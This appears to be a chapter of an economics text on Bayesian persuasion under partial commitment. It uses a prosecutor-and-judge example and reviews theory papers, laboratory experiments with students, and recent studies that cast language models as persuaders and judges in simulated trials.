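The National Registry of Exonerations, in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020), examined 2,400 exonerations in the United States and found that police or prosecutors had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44 percent of them. The disclosure rule therefore fails to bind some prosecutors, but the figure cannot be used to estimate how often they break it, because exonerated defendants are not a random sample of convicted ones and successful concealment leaves no record.

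Sponsors of clinical trials also break their reporting rules. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, found that only 41 percent of trials met the one-year deadline. By the time of the study, 64 percent had reported, on time or late.

### A rule that binds only some of the time

If a duty binds some prosecutors and not others, the judge has to allow for both kinds. Suppose the prosecutor announces a rule for reporting on defendants, and his office follows it with probability ρ. (In earlier sections, ρ was the weight he puts on justice.) Otherwise he learns whether the defendant is guilty and reports whatever suits him. The judge knows ρ and the announced rule, but she cannot tell whether a given report followed it. Fréchette and colleagues vary this probability in their game.

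Take first a prosecutor whose reports nobody can verify. If the word "guilty" wins convictions, he says it about every defendant whenever he is free to choose. In 100 trials, that puts 70(1 − ρ) innocent people under the word "guilty", whatever rule he announced. The judge convicts on it only if it covers at least as many guilty people as innocent ones, and there are only 30 guilty people. So he needs

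70(1 − ρ) ≤ 30, which means ρ ≥ 4/7.

When ρ is below 4/7, even a perfectly honest rule gets the prosecutor no convictions. For example, if ρ is 0.5, 30 guilty defendants and 35 innocent ones are called guilty, and the judge acquits them all. At 4/7, an honest rule is just enough for the judge to convict. Above 4/7, the prosecutor can announce a rule that calls an innocent defendant guilty with probability 1 − 4/(7ρ), which is 2/7 when ρ is 0.8 and the familiar 3/7 when ρ is 1. At any ρ from 4/7 upwards, the rule's errors and the lies he tells when he is free add up to 30 innocent defendants called guilty. Together with the 30 guilty defendants, this gives him 60 convictions.

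Now suppose that he always has proof of the truth, which he may withhold but not forge. To convict innocent people, he needs the judge to convict when he is silent. She will do that only if enough of the silent cases involve guilty defendants, so he has to announce that he will withhold his proof of guilt. When he is free to choose, he shows proof of guilt and stays silent about the innocent. The silent group then contains at most 30ρ guilty people and at least 70(1 − ρ) innocent ones, and the judge convicts it only if

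30ρ ≥ 70(1 − ρ), which means ρ ≥ 0.7.

When ρ is below 0.7, the judge acquits whenever the prosecutor is silent, so he gets the 30 convictions that he can prove. When ρ is 0.7 or higher, he can add innocent people to the group he stays silent about until it contains 30ρ of them. The judge convicts these innocent people and all 30 guilty defendants, some of whom he proves guilty and some of whom he stays silent about. His conviction rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.3ρ.

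| ρ | Convictions, unverifiable reports | Correct verdicts | Convictions, verifiable evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 51 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 70 | 54 | 76 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

When evidence is verifiable, the judge does better if the prosecutor cannot commit. When ρ is 0.6, the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions if he can lie.

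The figures for verifiable evidence depend on Fréchette and colleagues' assumption that a prosecutor who would win either way shows his proof of guilt. If he withheld it even when he was free to choose, all 30 guilty defendants would be in the silent group, and he could get 60 convictions once ρ reached 4/7, just as with unverifiable reports. The assumption seems reasonable, since a prosecutor with proof of guilt has no obvious reason to withhold it.

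Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse the unverifiable case for any finite number of states and actions, with a sender who cares only about the action. They prove that the sudden drop at 4/7 is typical. Whenever commitment benefits the sender, a tiny loss of credibility causes a large fall in his payoff at some prior. But the drop rarely comes at full credibility. A sender loses almost nothing from a very small chance of tampering as long as he can get his favourite action without ruling out any state.

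The prosecutor can tamper often and still get convictions only because this judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If the threshold were 0.9, the prosecutor could report at most 3.3 innocent people as guilty for every 30 guilty ones. That requires 70(1 − ρ) to be at most 3.3, so ρ must be at least 0.952. If his office breaks its own rule in one case out of 20, ρ is 0.95, just below this minimum, and he gets no convictions. A judge who demands certainty would never convict if there were any chance of tampering.

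A weaker institution can also help the receiver. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with even odds. The firm invests 2 if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4, nothing if it is below 1/4, and 1 in between. With full credibility, the report moves the firm's probability to either 3/4 or 1/4, and the firm invests 1.5 on average. If the leader can tamper with a third of reports, she has to commission one that reveals everything, or good news will not persuade the firm to invest 2. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If she can tamper more often than that, good news is no longer convincing, so the firm invests 1 regardless of the report and its profit falls back to 0.25.

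The judge gets no such benefit, as the constant 70 in the table shows. When the blood test clears someone, it already proves innocence, so the prosecutor cannot become more credible by making that result more revealing. The bank's bad report, by contrast, leaves the firm unsure, so the leader can make it more revealing.

These models assume that the receiver knows the announced rule. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) replaces that knowledge with an audited record of past reports and what turned out to be true. For example, one office might always follow the blood-test rule, while another is honest 4 times in 7 and otherwise calls everyone guilty. Out of every 100 defendants, each office calls about 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people "guilty", so their records look alike. The judge cannot tell the offices apart, but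 she doesn't need to, because a "guilty" report is equally likely to be true from either.

Zhang and Li require the receiver to prefer following the advice by some margin, so that they can be confident a finite record will persuade her. The blood test leaves the judge no margin. A prosecutor who aimed at 0.55 instead would give her one, but would get about 5 fewer convictions. Zhang and Li's method also requires that the sender cannot influence the audited cases, so it would not work if the prosecutor behaved well only during the audit.

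### A judge who can only count

Outsiders can often see how many messages of each kind a sender issues, but not how he assigns them. Universities publish grade distributions, for example, but few people can check whether a particular student deserved an A. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain by reassigning messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same.

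One of their examples uses the same numbers as the courtroom. A dealer has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and a buyer will take a car if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. If the dealer can fully commit to a rule, his best one passes all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Selling any car is worth 2 to him, keeping a good one is worth 1, and keeping a bad one is worth nothing.

Once buyers trust the word "pass", the dealer can fail the 30 good cars and pass 30 more bad ones in their place. He still passes 60 cars and fails 40, so nobody notices, and his total payoff rises from 120 to 150. The same temptation undermines every rule that would sell any cars, so he sells nothing. If buyers take some cars and refuse others, the accepted group has a higher share of good cars, and the dealer gains by swapping some of those good cars for bad ones from the refused group.

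A school with the same numbers has no such problem if it gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping a strong student who passed for a weak one who failed would lower its payoff, so its best rule is credible.

The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 from any conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If he swaps a guilty defendant in the "guilty" group for an innocent one outside it, he gets the same number of convictions, so he gains nothing. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure rule is credible for a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state. A judge who can check only that the prosecutor says "guilty" in 60 percent of cases may therefore still convict when he says it.

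The prosecutor passes this test only because he doesn't care which defendants receive the 60 "guilty" reports, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. If telling guilty people from innocent ones takes any effort, he would rather assign the reports at random, and the judge would then be convicting people who are guilty with probability 0.3. Even a slight preference for convicting the guilty would give him a reason to keep to the rule, as the school has. A slight preference the other way, perhaps because innocent defendants are easier to prosecute, would put him in the dealer's position.

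With more than two actions, a sender can cheat by moving cases in a cycle as well as by swapping pairs. For example, he could move one case from A to B, another from B to C and a third from C to A, leaving the totals unchanged. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no such cycle would raise the sender's payoff.

### Secret tests

Registration binds a company to the trials it registers, but the company may run others. According to Dai and colleagues, drug companies do not preregister their trials of drugs already on the market, and sometimes conceal or delay the results. They cite Merck's delay in releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and legal filings which revealed that GSK had concealed evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

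In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender runs all his tests in secret. He can run at least one, but the receiver does not know how many. The sender can show whichever results he likes but cannot forge any. A prosecutor in this position can still get 60 convictions by repeating a single test as often as he can and showing a match if he ever gets one. The judge expects this, so the test has to be more accurate than the ordinary blood test.

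Suppose half of prosecutors can run the test once and the other half twice, with independent results. The test always matches the guilty and matches 32 percent of the innocent. A prosecutor with two attempts gets at least one match for 54 percent of innocent defendants, so the average across all prosecutors is 43 percent, or 3 in 7. When a prosecutor chooses to show a match, the judge therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to guilt, although she would assign 0.57 if she knew that he had run the test only once.

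The result holds only if every prosecutor has at least one test. If one in ten prosecutors had none, they could not incriminate anybody, and 3 of the 30 guilty defendants would go free. The judge convicts at most one innocent person for each guilty one, so convictions would fall to 54.

Dai and colleagues instead let the sender run one public test first, followed by an unknown number of secret ones. Whether he can still get his full-commitment payoff depends on the beliefs that his best public test produces. Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the sender would do better by proving some state that is still possible under it. He then has a reason to run a secret test and show the result only if it helps him.

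The blood test leaves the judge with a belief in the defendant's guilt of either 0 or 0.5. At 0, she is sure that the defendant is innocent and acquits, so proving innocence would not change the verdict. At 0.5, she convicts, so proving guilt would not change the verdict, and proving innocence would lose the prosecutor the conviction. Neither belief is non-credible, so the judge has no reason to suspect a secret test after a match. Dai and colleagues prove that the prosecutor can then get his 60 convictions in some equilibrium, however many tests he might be able to run.

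There may also be a worse equilibrium for him. If the judge puts no upper limit on the number of tests he might have run, she can treat anything short of proof of guilt as a sign that he is hiding proof of innocence. No number of extra results would reassure her, because he could always have run one more. He then does best to reveal everything, and he gets 30 convictions.

If the judge has a third possible verdict, the test that replaces the blood test can be unsafe. Suppose the judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes two years in prison if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three years if it is 2/3 or more. The prosecutor wants the longest average sentence. With full commitment, he orders a test that matches all 30 guilty defendants and 60 of the innocent ones. The judge gives all 90 matching defendants two years, so the average sentence over all defendants is 1.8 years.

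After a match, the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability 1/3, but this belief is non-credible. Proving guilt would raise the sentence from two years to three, so a prosecutor with access to a secret DNA test would run it, show proof of guilt and hide proof of innocence. A judge who expects this lowers her estimate of guilt below 1/3 when she sees only a match, and she acquits.

The prosecutor could reassure a judge who knew exactly how many secret tests he could run, as in the earlier case of three tests. Suppose instead that the judge knows only that half of prosecutors can run one secret test and the other half none. Dai and colleagues show that with these sentences and any prior below 1/3, the prosecutor cannot get his full-commitment payoff. He has to make the public test more accurate, so that his silence afterwards does less to weaken his case.

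For example, the public test could match the 30 guilty defendants and 37.5 of the innocent ones. Prosecutors with a secret test then use it to pick out 22.5 of the matching defendants, 15 guilty and 7.5 innocent, who get three years each. The 45 other matching defendants include 15 guilty people, exactly a third, so the judge gives them two years. The average sentence is 1.58 years, about an eighth less than under full commitment, because the judge suspects secret tests.

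The loss depends on how uncertain the judge is about the number of tests. Dai and colleagues prove that if she is almost sure of the number, some equilibrium gives the prosecutor almost his full-commitment payoff. If he might plausibly have any of a large number of tests, a non-credible belief can keep his payoff below that level in every equilibrium.

The more optimistic result in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* covers the three-verdict court too, but only under a looser definition of equilibrium. That definition lets the judge respond to an unexpected proof of guilt by believing the defendant innocent, which deters the prosecutor from looking for one. It is hard to accept that a rational judge would respond this way. When the paper requires beliefs to respect the evidence, its condition for a sender who does not care about the state matches that of Dai and colleagues, which the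 two-verdict courtroom satisfies.

### A prosecutor with a hunch

A prosecutor who already knows whether the defendant is guilty may reveal something by his choice of test. In the earlier comparison of the blood test and the DNA test, he can get 30 or 60 convictions, depending on what the judge infers from that choice. More often, a prosecutor has only a hunch. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, studies senders with this kind of partial information and reviews earlier work on informed senders.

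A prosecutor who is confident of guilt has less to fear from a more accurate test, so one might expect him to order it. The judge would then take a vague test as a sign of doubt, which would push even doubtful prosecutors to order more accurate ones. Jiang reports that Jonas Hedlund reached this conclusion in 2017 for tests that cost nothing, using a standard restriction on beliefs: the receiver attributes an unexpected choice to the type of sender with the most to gain from it. In the equilibria that survive this restriction, either the choice of test reveals the sender's hunch or every sender orders a test that reveals the state.

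The conclusion is weaker when the judge can only convict or acquit. Jiang finds that many equilibria then survive in which all prosecutors order the same imperfect test, whatever their hunch. In all these equilibria, a bad result proves innocence, as it does with the blood test. So this restriction on beliefs does not determine how many innocent people the prosecutor can get convicted.

Jiang's main result is that how much the receiver learns depends on whether good or bad news costs more. In a drug trial, a patient who does not recover needs further treatment, so bad news costs more. Confident companies then run more informative trials to set themselves apart, and the regulator learns more than if everyone knew how confident they were. Now suppose a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for every feature of a prototype that works. Good news then costs more, and a confident founder expects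 a lot of it. If the difference in cost is large enough, confident and doubtful founders may build the same limited prototype, and the investor can learn less than if the founders had known nothing in advance.

### When commitment is worth having

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor would gain a lot from being able to commit to a disclosure rule. Kamenica and Lin (2024) show in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, with finitely many states and actions and barring rare coincidences in the payoffs, commitment is valuable to a sender exactly when the sender's best disclosure rule involves randomization.

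To see why, suppose that his best rule under commitment always sends the same message in the same state, but that in some state he would rather send a different one. He could then have written a slightly different rule, which sends that other message in that state a small fraction of the time. Apart from those rare coincidences, the receiver's response to each message is strictly better for her than any alternative, so a small enough change would not alter her responses, and the new rule would be better for him. This contradicts the assumption that the first rule was best, so he never wishes to switch and would follow the rule without being bound to it.

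Under his best rule, the prosecutor calls a random 3 in 7 innocent defendants guilty, so he does need commitment. If the law allowed only rules without chance, he would reveal everything and get 30 convictions. He gets none from talk alone, so commitment would still have some value. A prosecutor who cares more about a correct verdict than about a conviction wants to reveal everything, and he can do that through talk alone.

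Kamenica and Lin apply the result to schools. They call a grading policy fair if it gives the same grade to students who are alike in every respect that matters to the employer or the school. If a school gains from binding itself to a policy, it prefers to grade unfairly. The blood test is also unfair in this sense, because it clears some innocent defendants and incriminates others based on blood group, which has nothing to do with guilt.

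If every combination of payoffs is equally likely and there are many states, commitment has no value to the sender in about a quarter of cases when the receiver has two actions. With three actions, the share falls to 1 in 27.

### Fines instead of a disclosure rule

A prosecutor who cannot commit to a disclosure rule may still be able to commit to paying a fine. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) analyses games in which players promise, before anyone knows the state, to make payments that depend on the receiver's action and the true state, which is verified after the receiver acts. The sender can still say whatever he likes, but the promised payments change what he wants to say.

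Suppose the prosecutor signs a contract to pay a fine of 2 whenever the judge convicts an innocent person. A conviction is worth only 1 to him, so he now wants innocent defendants acquitted. The judge can believe him, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and he never pays the fine.

To get 60 convictions, he chooses his contract by lottery, drawing the one with the fine with probability 4/7 and one without it with probability 3/7. He sees which he has drawn, while the judge knows only the odds. He tells the truth if the fine applies and calls every defendant guilty if it does not. Over many trials, he calls all the guilty defendants and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones guilty. When he says "guilty", the judge therefore puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. He still never pays the fine, because he lies only when it does not apply.

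The lottery serves the same purpose as the bag of marked balls in the earlier version of the courtroom. The prosecutor with the bag would misreport his ball if nothing bound him, but the prosecutor with the lottery has no wish to break the rule. The draw has to stay private, because if the judge could see it, she would believe him when the fine applied and ignore him when it did not, and he would average only 17 convictions.

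Geffner proves that private lotteries over fines give any sender his Bayesian persuasion payoff, as long as the players settle on the equilibrium that is best for him. The best lottery also takes little computation to find, while finding the best single schedule of fines is NP-hard even with two actions, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem.

The sender can also offer payments to the receiver. In court that would be a bribe, and it would not help this prosecutor. If he paid the judge 0.2 for every conviction, her threshold would fall to 0.4 and she would convict 75 defendants in 100. He would keep 0.8 from each conviction, or 60 in total, the same as without the bribe. Geffner's own example is a shopkeeper who promises a refund if a product proves defective.

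Verifying the state is much easier for a shop than for a court. A customer soon finds out whether an appliance works, but a wrongful conviction may take decades to come to light, if it ever does. A fine that depends on discovering the truth deters little when discovery is unlikely. If the truth came out in only one case in ten, the fine would have to be more than ten times the value of a conviction to keep the prosecutor honest.

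## The courtroom game played by students and by language models

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can win 60 convictions only if he realises that a test which incriminates some innocent people serves him better than an accurate one, and if the judge convicts when the evidence leaves her exactly undecided. Fréchette and colleagues tested whether people play this way by paying 384 undergraduates at New York University to play the game under six sets of rules. The rules varied what the sender could say and how likely he was to be bound by the disclosure rule he announced.

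### An urn in place of a defendant

Each round began with a random draw from an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guessed the colour and earned $2 if she was right. The sender earned $2 whenever she guessed red, whatever the actual colour. A red ball corresponds to a guilty defendant, and guessing red corresponds to convicting. The prior is 1/3 instead of 0.3, and the threshold is still 0.5. A sender who can fully commit does best by saying "red" about every red ball and half of the blue ones. A rational receiver then guesses red in two rounds out of three.

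The sender first chose a disclosure rule, using sliders to set how often each colour of ball would produce the message "red", the message "blue" or an empty message. The receiver saw this rule. The sender then learned the ball's colour and could privately change the rule for that colour. With probability ρ, the computer used the original rule to generate the message, and otherwise it used the revised one. The receiver did not know which rule had produced her message.

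Fréchette and colleagues set ρ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and left out the revision when ρ was 1. At each value, some senders could send any message about any ball. The software stopped others from saying "red" about a blue ball or "blue" about a red one, but they could still conceal either color by sending the empty message.

Each student kept the same rules and role for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Both players saw the full result after every round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, when the students had some practice.

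With a prior of 1/3, partial commitment starts to help once ρ reaches 1/2 if the sender can misreport, and once ρ reaches 2/3 if the sender can only conceal. So the announced rule should make no difference to the outcome at ρ = 0.2, but should matter in both cases at ρ = 0.8.

### Measuring what the sender reveals

Fréchette and colleagues compared the six groups using a single measure of how much a sender reveals. They worked out how a perfectly rational receiver would respond to each sender's disclosure rule, then calculated the correlation between the colour of the ball and that receiver's guess. Using an imaginary receiver keeps the real receivers' mistakes out of the measure.

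The correlation is 1 if the guess always matches the ball, and it counts as 0 if the guess never varies. For the best rule under full commitment, a third of rounds have a red ball and a red guess, a third have a blue ball and a red guess, and a third have a blue ball and a blue guess. The correlation is then

(1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3) / √(1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) = (1/9) / (2/9) = 0.5.

The first number in the numerator is the share of rounds in which the ball and the guess are both red. The product subtracted from it is what that share would be if the guess were independent of the ball.

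| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can only conceal, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only conceal, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Sender can misreport, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can misreport, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The main prediction held. As commitment rose from 0.2 to 1, senders who could misreport revealed more, and senders who could only conceal revealed less. A general habit, such as being more careful or more honest when an announcement is binding, would have moved both groups in the same direction. But the rise was only 68 percent of the predicted size, and the fall was only 26 percent.

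The students' behaviour within a single round supports the same conclusion. When ρ was 0.8, each sender chose a rule before seeing the ball and could revise it afterwards. Among those who could misreport, the announced rules had an average correlation of 0.43 and the revised ones 0.02, because senders who had promised to admit to a blue ball said "red" once they saw one. Among those who could only conceal, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Some of these senders had announced that they would hide red balls but then showed them.

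Receivers seem to have expected this. When ρ was 0.2, their guesses hardly depended on what the announced rule implied about the ball. When ρ was 1, they guessed red more often the stronger the evidence was under that rule.

### Where the prediction failed

With full commitment, the ability to misreport should make no difference. A sender who can only conceal can stay silent about all the red balls and half of the blue ones, and prove that the remaining balls are blue. Silence then gives the receiver the same information as the word "red" would from a sender who can misreport, and the receiver guesses red in two rounds out of three. But the observed correlations were 0.77 for senders who could only conceal and 0.34 for those who could misreport.

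Part of the second group's shortfall comes from using correlation as the measure. If a sender calls about 11 of every 20 blue balls "red" instead of 10, the probability that a ball called "red" is red falls from 0.5 to 10/21, or 0.476. A rational receiver then always guesses blue, so the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0, although the sender has revealed almost as much as before.

Fréchette and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't drop abruptly in this way. It is the average posterior for red when the ball is red minus the average when it is blue. Under the best rule, these averages are 0.5 and 0.25, a difference of 0.25. The sender who says "red" slightly too often still scores 0.21. With full commitment, the observed difference was 0.30 for senders who could misreport and 0.69 for those who could only conceal. By this measure, the first group revealed slightly more than predicted.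 The gap between the two groups is large whichever measure is used, and it is the more secure finding.

On the same measure, senders who could misreport showed a difference of 0.11 at a commitment of 0.2, compared with a predicted difference of 0. They revealed some information about the ball, as senders in cheap-talk experiments usually do, but too little to change a rational receiver's guess.

### Senders who ignore their power to commit

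Individual senders played very differently, which the averages don't show. Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the senders' choices at ρ = 0.8 into four typical patterns for each kind of rules. Most senders kept to one pattern, which a typical sender followed more than 80 percent of the time.

When senders could misreport, 46 percent of choices were close to the prediction, with an average correlation of 0.51. In another 30 percent, the sender announced that he would call every ball "red", and then did so. A sender without commitment behaves this way, and a rational receiver ignores him. Senders reported honestly in 9 percent of choices, and the remaining 15 percent followed no clear pattern.

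When senders could only conceal, 23 percent of choices matched the prediction. In 33 percent, the sender announced that he would show every red ball and stay silent about every blue one, again as a sender without commitment would do. In this version of the game, that plan reveals nearly everything, and the correlation was 0.94.

Fréchette and colleagues call this behaviour *commitment blindness*. A commitment-blind sender announces the rule he would follow if nothing bound him to it. In the courtroom, instead of 60 convictions, such a prosecutor would win none if he could misreport and 30 if he could only conceal. Commitment blindness therefore lowers the amount of information when senders can misreport and raises it when they can only conceal, which is the pattern in the table.

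To see how much of the gap this could explain, Fréchette and colleagues built a model in which both players make random mistakes, but less often make those that would lower their payoff more. Its senders choose among the students' typical rules. At full commitment, the model produces correlations of 0.72 and 0.41, a gap 70 to 80 percent as large as the observed one. This fit is less impressive because the list of typical rules came from the same data, separately for each group. The model shows that commitment blindness and ordinary error together can produce most of the gap, but it doesn't predict the blindness.

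The name also describes what these students did but doesn't explain why. They may have misunderstood what it meant to be bound, expected receivers to take the word "red" at face value, or simply announced what they planned to do afterwards. Fréchette and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Choosing a rule for both colours is also harder than choosing a message for a ball one has already seen.

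Whatever its cause, the gap gives the receiver a reason to want misreporting banned. The standard theory offers no such reason, because a sender who is fully bound to his rule reveals the same amount with or without the ban. In the experiment, receivers got much more information when misreporting was banned.

### Other explanations for the gap

The receivers were not perfectly rational, so the senders may have been adapting to them. In an extra version of the game with only two messages, receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the probability of red was above 1/2, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They also reacted to the word itself. When the probability of red was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after the message "red" but only 38 percent after "blue". Some guessed blue even when the rule and the message together proved that the ball was red.

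Most receivers still behaved consistently, guessing red when its probability was above a personal threshold, though for many of them that threshold was not 0.5. A sender facing such people should aim higher than 0.5, as should a prosecutor who does not know which judge he will get. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the best replies to the receivers they observed. At full commitment, these replies yield a correlation of 0.60 for senders who can misreport and 0.75 for those who can only conceal.

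The second figure is very close to the observed 0.77, so senders who could only conceal were, on average, about as open as was optimal given how receivers behaved. The first figure is much higher than the observed 0.34. Senders who could misreport should have responded to stubborn receivers by revealing more, but they revealed less. The receivers' behaviour accounts for about a third of the gap, 0.15 out of 0.43.

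At full commitment, receivers responded to an empty message much as other receivers responded to the word "red" when it carried the same evidence. Their guesses don't suggest that they distrusted every empty message, which would have forced senders who could only conceal to show everything.

A dislike of lying cannot explain the gap either, because it would make senders who could misreport more informative than predicted, and their average correlation was lower than predicted. Generosity towards the receiver also fails to explain it. A sender who calls every ball red earns nothing from a rational receiver, who guesses blue and makes an average of $1.33. A more informative rule would have earned both of them more.

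Fréchette and colleagues also consider models in which players think only a few steps ahead, which fit cheap-talk experiments well. With full commitment, the receiver sees the sender's rule and doesn't have to guess the strategy, so the models' results depend on how the least sophisticated senders behave. If those senders always tell the truth, both groups reveal more than predicted. If they always send the same message, both reveal less, so neither assumption moves the groups in opposite directions.

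The game may also have been too complicated. When senders who could misreport no longer had the option of an empty message, their choices became less erratic and the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.41, still below 0.50. Complexity therefore explains some of that group's shortfall, but less than half.

In a second extra version, described in the published appendix, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) made receivers harder to persuade without making the sender's task more complicated. A correct guess of blue still earned $2, but a correct guess of red earned only 67 cents, which raised the receiver's threshold to 3/4. The sender should now call only 1 in 6 blue balls "red", instead of half. The students therefore gave the stricter judge better evidence, as the theory predicts, but the difference between the average posteriors rose only from 0.30 to 0.42, short of the predicted 0.63. One group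 of senders kept using rules that would have been roughly right for the easier receiver but were too weak for this one.

### Simpler versions of the game

In other experiments, people come closer to the theory when choosing a disclosure rule is easier. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) replaced the sliders with cards and envelopes. The sender had two red cards and three blue ones and put each into a red or a blue envelope. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes. A computer picked an envelope at random, and the receiver guessed the colour of the card inside. As before, she earned money for a correct guess and the sender earned money for a guess of red.

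The sender can put both red cards and one blue card into red envelopes. A red envelope then contains a red card with probability 2/3, and the receiver guesses red in three rounds out of five. If the sender puts a second blue card into a red envelope, the probability falls to 1/2, and the two guesses are equally good for the receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver breaks such ties in the sender's favour. The receiver would then guess red in four rounds out of five, so adding the second blue card would be the sender's best choice.

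Real receivers did not reliably break ties that way. They guessed red only about 60 percent of the time when the two colours were equally likely, according to Lu (2017), *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, a workshop commentary. If the sender put two blue cards in red envelopes, he would win 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent of rounds, compared with 60 percent if he put in only one. The courtroom prosecutor can avoid a tie by giving up almost none of his chance of conviction. With five cards, the smallest change that avoids a tie is large, so the best rule depends on how receivers break ties.

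In Nguyen's pilot, senders could fill the envelopes however they liked and played 16 paid rounds. Their choices looked random. According to Lu, about a third fitted the theory, with little improvement over time. Nguyen then cut the options to four, extended the game to 80 paid rounds, and showed senders the average payoff each option had earned so far. The share of senders choosing the best option rose from about a third to about 70 percent. Receivers guessed as the theory predicted in 91 percent of rounds.

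The improvement shows that most people can find the best rule when they can see how much each one has paid. It is weaker evidence that they understand why that rule is best, since a sender who picked the option with the highest past average would usually find it too. Even with this help, only about half of the senders settled on the best option. About a quarter settled on a different one, and the rest never settled. Lu suggests that some may have tried the best option early, been unlucky, and been put off by its low average.

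Lu also mentions that some receivers may have guessed blue to punish senders who chose uninformative rules. A rational judge never does this, because she gains nothing by acquitting a defendant who is probably guilty. In a 2018 experiment, Au and Li added such reactions to the theory by assuming that receivers reward or punish senders for how the senders treat them. Their senders chose the receiver's posteriors directly, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. Fréchette and colleagues report that the results still departed from the standard theory in some respects. Calculation errors are therefore unlikely to explain all the departures seen in other experiments.

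A sender with money can also try to pay the receiver to take the action the sender wants. *Incentives or Persuasion* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compared payment with persuasion in two games that are parallel in theory. Senders did better by persuading, because receivers demanded more when offered money than when offered information. Senders' rules were also close to the prediction on average. Fréchette and colleagues call the design remarkably simple, but point out that it is simple partly because it built some of the predicted behaviour into the players' tasks.

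In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) report strong support for Kamenica and Gentzkow in a game with one sender, where the sender used a noisy rule and the receiver followed it. They also ran a version in which two rival senders disclosed information publicly, one after the other. Together, the two senders revealed more than a single sender did, and receivers earned more, but the senders did not reach the full disclosure that theory predicts.

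In all of these studies, senders used partial disclosure and receivers responded to it in roughly the right way. More senders tended to find a good rule when the design gave them fewer options or more feedback, so the exact figure of 60 convictions may not apply to an inexperienced prosecutor. A drug company or a school has more time than a student to work out what suits it, but none of these experiments tested professionals.

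### Language models at the Old Bailey

Researchers have begun to put language models in the roles of sender and receiver. How much such a study can show about the theory depends on the task. In the bargaining games of Lin and colleagues, for example, the prompt gave a formula for each player's expected payoff, based on the probability of each message and each action. A model could look for a good disclosure rule by calculation, without having to judge how a receiver would interpret a piece of evidence.

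In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue in ordinary language for a claim taken from debate datasets, while another reported how far it agreed. Training made even a small model much more persuasive. The framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, but in training the sender knows the state when it writes its message, and the receiver sees the message but no disclosure rule. Because the sender isn't committed to a rule, the game is closer to cheap talk.

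*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turned trial records from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into persuasion games. The prosecution wants a conviction, and the court wants a correct verdict. A language model split each trial into a fixed set of pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each one pointed to guilt. Human raters largely agreed with the ratings.

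In their first tests, a fixed procedure presented all the evidence over three rounds, and only the court was a language model. The procedure started with either the evidence that most favoured the prosecution or the evidence that favoured it least. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases when the strongest evidence came first and in 22 percent when it came last. A rational court's verdicts could also differ at this point, because it would have seen different evidence in the two conditions. By the end, the court had seen the same evidence in both, so a rational court would reach the same verdict. Cheng and colleagues found that order still mattered for every model they tested, even when they told the models to use Bayes' rule. A prosecutor facing such a court could gain by choosing the order of his evidence, without hiding or inventing any of it.

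The larger models could also imitate particular errors when instructed to. With the strongest evidence presented first, a prompt describing a conservative judge, who underreacts to evidence, lowered GPT-5's first-round conviction rate from 87 to 26 percent. But the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, rose slightly when it should have fallen, from 93.5 to 97.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues then trained small models on several such updating rules, which reduced their error by 26.5 percent on settings outside the range used in training.

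They also fitted one of these rules to the verdicts of real Old Bailey judges. The stronger models matched the historical verdicts about 5 to 9 percent better when their prompts were based on the fitted rule than when the prompts described the judge as a character. Simulated courts may help researchers find out which evidence persuades which judge, but they cannot replace experiments with people.

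### Prosecutors trained only to persuade

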